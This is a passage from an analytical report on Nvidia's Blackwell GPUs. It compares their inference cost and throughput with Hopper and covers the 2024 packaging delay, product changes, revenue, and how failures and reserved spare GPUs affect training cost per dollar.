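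It is too early to rank the systems for agents because the results for the GB300, a rack with the faster Blackwell Ultra chip, conflict. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar*, the GB300 costs $0.008 per million tokens at 72 tokens per second per user, about a seventh of the B200's cost. But SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists $0.011 at 50 tokens per second, 54% more than the B200. A rack that can serve users at 72 tokens per second for $0.008 could serve them at 50 for no more than that, so the two figures probably come from different configurations or software.

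### Blackwell against Hopper

The gains over Hopper are much larger, and they vary even more with speed. In February 2026, SemiAnalysis found that the GB200 delivered up to 55 times the H100's throughput per GPU on DeepSeek-R1 at 75 tokens per second per user. At 116 tokens per second per user, the GB200 in FP4 reached up to 98 times the throughput of H100s that ran in FP8 with disaggregated serving and experts spread across many GPUs.

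Dividing a throughput gain by the ratio of ownership costs gives the gain in tokens per dollar. At a ratio of 1.6, the 55-fold throughput gain becomes about 34 times as many tokens per dollar. Patel and colleagues give 65 times for the 98-fold case, which implies a ratio of about 1.5. They also report 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar at 40 tokens per second, so the throughput gain at that speed was only about 15-fold.

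SemiAnalysis's newer figures show the same pattern with FP8 on both chips. The last column is the gain per dollar multiplied by the cost ratio of 1.59.

| Input / output tokens | Tokens per second per user | H100 cost per million tokens | GB200 cost per million tokens | Gain per dollar | Implied throughput gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 / 1,024 | 54 | $0.59 | $0.082 | 7× | 11× |
| 8,192 / 1,024 | 77 | $1.45 | $0.091 | 16× | 25× |
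| 8,192 / 1,024 | 100 | $2.18 | $0.11 | 20× | 32× |
| 1,024 / 1,024 | 41 | $1.21 | $0.096 | 13× | 20× |
| 1,024 / 1,024 | 70 | $4.20 | $0.117 | 36× | 57× |
| 1,024 / 1,024 | 99 | $13.92 | $0.216 | 64× | 102× |

SemiAnalysis interpolates between measured points, so some of these numbers are estimates. For disaggregated systems, it calculates per-GPU figures using only the number of prefill GPUs or decode GPUs rather than the total. It warns that this makes the costs of these systems hard to compare with those of ordinary servers.

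The ratio grows mostly because the H100's cost rises so steeply. With short prompts, it rises more than elevenfold between 41 and 99 tokens per second, while the GB200's slightly more than doubles. The H100 system handles about 584 requests at once at the lower speed and about 8 at the higher one. Ibarra and colleagues warn of this effect in their comparison of Rubin with the GB300. They write that Rubin's lead looks largest at 300 tokens per second because that is the highest speed the GB300 can reach, and only barely.

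Patel and Nishball thought that the long prompt in Nvidia's 2024 scenario, together with the 5-second limit on the first token, had inflated Blackwell's gain. In the tests in the table, however, longer prompts go with smaller gains. A likely reason is that at FP8 a GB200 does the arithmetic of prefill only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Chen and colleagues describe no limit on the wait for the first token in their benchmark. If there is none, the deadline in Nvidia's scenario probably hurt Hopper more than the length of the prompt did.

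### An outside check

For its tests, SemiAnalysis got access from Nvidia to a GB200 rack, and later to GB300 racks and servers with Nvidia's other recent GPUs. Nvidia engineers also helped tune the Blackwell and Hopper configurations, and they had more reason to perfect Blackwell, the chip Nvidia wanted to sell. But AMD also supplied hardware and engineers, and SemiAnalysis publishes the code and test runs so that others can repeat them.

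Companies also submit results for set models and speeds to MLPerf Inference, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The September 2025 round included a test of DeepSeek-R1 in which users had to get the first token within 2 seconds and then 12.5 tokens per second. Nvidia reported 2,327 tokens per second per GPU for the GB200, 4.2 times the H200's 556. At the July 2026 costs, that is about 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar. Without a speed requirement, the GB200's throughput was 3.2 times the H200's. MLCommons did not verify the H200 results.

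Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that is not a mixture of experts, gave similar results. In the April 2025 round, the GB200 delivered up to 3.4 times the H200's throughput per GPU. Nvidia also advertised "up to 30x" from that round, but this figure compares a whole rack with a single server, and most of the difference comes from the rack having nine times as many GPUs. It is separate from the 30-fold gain that Nvidia promised in 2024. In September 2025, the gain per GPU rose to more than five times on a version of the test that requires faster responses.

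Software updates have since changed these results considerably. By April 2026, a GB300 rack ran the DeepSeek-R1 test up to 2.7 times as fast as it had six months earlier, according to Nvidia. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports a further speedup of up to 1.6 times from Nvidia's software by September. Hopper's software had matured earlier, and one of SemiAnalysis's H200 tests showed no improvement in four months. If the GB200 had also become 2.7 times as fast while the H200 did not improve, the GB200's lead at 12.5 tokens per second would have grown from 4.2-fold to about 11-fold.

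### Did Nvidia promise too little?

Patel and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that Huang had "under promised & overdelivered". Nvidia had promised "up to" 30 times the H100's throughput, and SemiAnalysis measured multiples of 55 and 98, even though its H100s ran better software than anyone had in 2024. The verdict is correct as a statement about the largest gain a buyer could find.

But Nvidia had promised a 30-fold gain at 20 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis's own data imply a gain of about 15-fold at 40 tokens per second, and MLPerf tests measured about a 4-fold gain over the H200 at 12.5. The gain passed 30-fold only at speeds well above 20. None of these tests repeated Nvidia's full scenario, so its claim remains unproven.

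For the same reason, the 55-fold result does not refute Patel and Nishball's estimate of less than 8-fold, which they made for 20 tokens per second, short prompts, GPT-4 and an H200 baseline. The MLPerf result comes closest to those conditions in speed and baseline, and it fits the estimate, at least with 2025 software.

The relevant figure for a buyer depends on how fast the service has to be. In February 2026, a typical provider served DeepSeek-R1 at about 35 tokens per second per user, and at that speed the gain was closer to 15-fold than to 55-fold. Some customers pay for much more speed. The cloud company Nebius offered DeepSeek-R1 at 167 tokens per second, and Anthropic had begun to sell a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that was about 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price. Hopper can barely compete at such speeds, and Nvidia's claim of a 30-fold gain understated Blackwell's advantage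 there.

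## What shipped, when, and how it served for training

Blackwell shipped later than planned and in a different order from the one SemiAnalysis had expected. Patel and Nishball wrote in April 2024 that the air-cooled B100 would ship first and the B200 "very soon after". They described the liquid-cooled GB200 NVL72 last and gave no date for it.

The shipping order depended on how much each product required of a data center. In March 2024, Patel and colleagues explained that Nvidia had designed the B100 to reach the market quickly, so it fits H100 servers and keeps their networking. The B200 used a redesigned server that fans could still cool. The GB200 rack draws about 125 kW, while most data centers provide 12 to 20 kW per rack.

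### The delay of 2024

In early August 2024, *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report of design flaws from The Information, a technology news site, which cited two unnamed people who helped produce the chip and its servers. A day later, SemiAnalysis published its own account, tracing the trouble mainly to CoWoS-L, TSMC's new method for joining several chips in one package.

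In the older method, CoWoS-S, the chips sit on a single slab of silicon that carries the wires between them. Silicon is brittle, and a thin slab gets harder to handle as it grows. CoWoS-L replaces most of the slab with an organic material and embeds small silicon bridges where the wiring has to be dense. Blackwell was the first high-volume product to use it. Patel and colleagues described several problems:

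- The dies, the bridges and the organic layers expand by different amounts when they heat up, which can warp the package.
- The bridges between the two main dies carry 10 TB/s and need very accurate placement. According to rumors, Nvidia had to redesign them, along with the top wiring layers of the GPU die itself.
- TSMC had too little CoWoS-L capacity. It was building a new plant and converting CoWoS-S lines, which made supply uneven.

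Nvidia confirmed only part of this. Its finance chief said in a written statement, quoted by Fierce Sensors, that the company had changed the GPU's mask, the template for printing circuits on silicon, to raise the share of working chips. In October, Huang blamed a design flaw that was "100% Nvidia's fault" and said TSMC had helped fix it, according to Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee (2024) in *Nvidia’s design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says*. A mask change fits the rumor about the die's wiring layers, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia partners indirectly confirm Blackwell B200 GPU delay* notes that the warping explanation had no official confirmation.

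The length of the delay depends on which original shipping date is used. Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee write that Nvidia had promised shipments in the second quarter of 2024, while Fortune (2024) says the original plan was the second half of the year. Nvidia shipped samples to customers in its second fiscal quarter, which ended in July.

The first rack deliveries slipped less than the large ones. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* reports that the GB200 NVL72 was due in early November 2024, then in January, and finally in the first week of December. But TrendForce's *GB200 Rack Supply Chain Requires Further Optimization* (2024) forecast mass production and peak shipments no earlier than the second or third quarter of 2025. SemiAnalysis had predicted in August that the problems would affect volumes more than the date of the first shipments.

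### What became of the B100 and the B200A

SemiAnalysis also predicted that Nvidia would use its scarce CoWoS-L capacity almost entirely for GB200 racks. It wrote that HGX servers with the B100 and B200 were "effectively now being cancelled" apart from small initial volumes, and that a cut-down chip, the B200A, would replace them. The B200A had a single compute die, so TSMC could package it with the older CoWoS-S method. Its memory bandwidth was up to 4 TB/s, less than the H200's.

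Other analysts disagreed at the time. The investment bank KeyBanc thought Nvidia had in effect canceled only the B100 and would prioritize the B200, according to Wccftech's *KeyBanc Believes That NVIDIA Has “Effectively Canceled” The B100 Chip*. TrendForce reported in *NVIDIA’s New B200A Targets OEM Customers* (2024) that both chips were still on schedule, and that the B100 was a transitional product that would give way to the others once Nvidia had filled existing orders.

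KeyBanc came closest on the B100 and B200. The eight-GPU B200 server became a regular product, which SemiAnalysis benchmarked in October 2025 and still describes in *NVIDIA B200*. The prediction that it would be cancelled was wrong, although it may have correctly described Nvidia's priorities during the months of shortage. The B100, which was supposed to open the generation, had dropped out of the schedule within about six months of the April report. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Renames Blackwell Ultra to B300 Series* (2024), published that October, has the B200 and GB200 shipping from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 and does not mention the B100.

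KeyBanc and SemiAnalysis were both wrong about the B200A. Nvidia replaced it with the B300A during the design process, and TrendForce took the change as a sign that demand for downgraded GPUs was weaker than expected. SemiAnalysis then expected the single-die chip to go into the HGX version of the next Blackwell generation. By August 2025, Tom's Hardware was describing a similar single-die chip for China, the B30A, with about half the B300's speed. Nvidia sent samples to Chinese customers, but the White House had decided not to allow sales, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025), which cites The Information.

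### Shipments and revenue

Nvidia had forecast "several billion dollars" of Blackwell revenue for its fourth fiscal quarter, which ended on 26 January 2025. Blackwell brought in $11.0 billion, or 31% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, according to the company's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2025 Results*. Nvidia called this the fastest product ramp in its history.

The commentary does not include the number of GPUs Nvidia sold, but SemiAnalysis's later price of $3.1 million per rack allows a rough estimate. At that price, the $11.0 billion would have bought about 3,500 complete racks, with 255,000 GPUs. The true number was probably higher, because other suppliers receive part of a rack's price. But even double this estimate would be far below the more than one million chips per quarter that, according to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia and TSMC were aiming for.

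Nvidia earned a lot from Blackwell even though TrendForce expected few racks before the spring. Part of the revenue presumably came from B200 servers. Nvidia also supplies other companies that assemble and deliver finished systems, so it can book a sale before a working rack reaches a data center.

Most later figures are totals for all data-center products, including Hopper and networking equipment. Nvidia reported $51.2 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025 and $193.7 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, and the company reported $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026.

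Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, accounts for the latest increase. It brought in $20 billion in the October quarter, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That leaves at most $87.6 billion for Blackwell and everything else, slightly less than the previous quarter's total. Blackwell was therefore still Nvidia's main business about two years after its first shipments, but it was probably no longer growing.

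The split between racks and eight-GPU servers is harder to establish because Nvidia's commentary doesn't break down Blackwell revenue that way. It does describe a move from "small NVLink 8" to "large NVLink 72" systems, and it says that large cloud companies, which SemiAnalysis had expected to prefer racks, led Blackwell sales. SemiAnalysis expected smaller cloud companies to buy mostly air-cooled systems because few of the data centers they rent space in could support liquid cooling. *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, a summary of Nvidia's November 2025 call with investors, attributes growth in computing revenue mainly to the GB300. These sources suggest that sales favored racks, but they don't give the racks' share.

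### Training

The April 2024 report's training estimates are in its paid part, but the public specifications suggest that a GB200 should do 1.58 times as much training per dollar as an H100 if both chips reach the same share of their peak speed. The GB200 offers about 2.5 times the H100's FP16 speed for 1.6 times the ownership cost. The 16-bit comparison is the relevant one for many buyers. In August 2024, Patel and colleagues found that most customers of smaller cloud companies trained in BF16, a 16-bit format that runs at the same speed as FP16, rather than FP8.

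A new chip is unlikely to match the utilization of an older one whose software has had time to improve. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball showed how much better software had helped the H100, using test runs on Nvidia's cluster in which 128 H100s trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Between January and December 2024, new versions of Nvidia's software raised utilization from 34% to 54% in BF16 and from 29.5% to 39.5% in FP8. The FP8 improvement cut the cost of training the model on 300 billion tokens from $218,000 to $162,000.

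These gains came in the H100's second year of mass deployment. A GB200 running at only 34% of its peak would be 1.6 times as fast as an H100 running at 54% of its own, just enough to cover the GB200's higher cost. So immature software could eliminate the GB200's entire advantage in performance per dollar, even on racks that never broke down.

The racks did break down. In August 2025, about seven months after the $11.0 billion quarter, Patel and Nishball reported that no one had yet done a large-scale training run on the GB200 NVL72. Companies were completing training runs for their most advanced models on H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs. Patel and Nishball blamed the software and the copper backplane, the cabling that carries NVLink traffic between the rack's GPUs. The backplane remained unreliable even after long burn-in tests, and operators complained that the tools for finding its faults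 were poor. It had already contributed to Blackwell's delays, according to *Nvidia's Christmas Present* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2024).

The part that gives the rack its lead in inference was therefore also its main weakness in training. A company that serves a model can run several independent copies and send users to another copy when one fails. In a typical large training run, all the GPUs work on the same model and combine their results at every step, so one failure can stop thousands of them. The run then has to resume from the last saved state and repeat the work done since.

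Patel and Nishball considered these problems temporary. They thought the GB200 had started only slightly more slowly than earlier generations, and they expected much better software by the end of 2025. Ibarra and colleagues found in July 2026 that the rack performed better, at least in inference, than it had during its early months in 2025.

### What failures and spare GPUs cost

When one GPU in an HGX server fails, the operator has to take all eight out of service. In a rack without spares, one failure can disable all 72 GPUs. Nvidia therefore recommends reserving at least one of the rack's 18 four-GPU compute trays. In their August 2024 article, Patel and colleagues explained that Nvidia chose 72 GPUs so that operators could reserve two trays and still have 64 GPUs at work. A model can be divided evenly among 64 GPUs in many ways, but 68 would allow few useful splits.

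The owner pays for the spare GPUs and for the hours when the rack is down. Compared with an H100, the training done per dollar is:

*speed ratio × share of GPUs at work × share of time running ÷ cost ratio*

The following hypothetical example uses the FP16 speeds and the cost ratio of 1.6, and assumes that the rack loses 10% of its time to failures.

| GB200 compared with H100 | Speed per GPU owned | Training per dollar |
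|---|---|---|
| All 72 GPUs always running | 2.53× | 1.58× |
| 64 running, 8 in reserve | 2.25× | 1.40× |
| 64 running, 10% of time lost | 2.02× | 1.26× |

With eight GPUs in reserve, the rack would have to lose 29% of its time before the H100 became cheaper. The margin is much thinner if the software also lags and the rack reaches only 45% utilization, against 54% for the H100. The last figure in the table then falls from 1.26 to 1.05. The example is somewhat unfair to the rack because it assumes the H100 has no spares or failures, so the 10% is best read as extra downtime relative to the H100. The example also leaves out engineers' time, which Patel and Nishball count as a cost of poor reliability.

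By the same arithmetic, the B200 server looks better for training than for inference. It is 2.27 times as fast as an H100 for 1.48 times the cost, which gives 1.54 times as much training per dollar. That is almost as good as a GB200 rack that never fails and better than one that keeps eight GPUs in reserve, although a B200 operator needs some spare servers too. Patel and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in August 2024, when they recommended HGX servers for training runs on fewer than 5,000 GPUs. However, the calculation ignores communication, and a model that exchanges a lot of data among more than eight GPUs would gain from the rack's larger NVLink domain.
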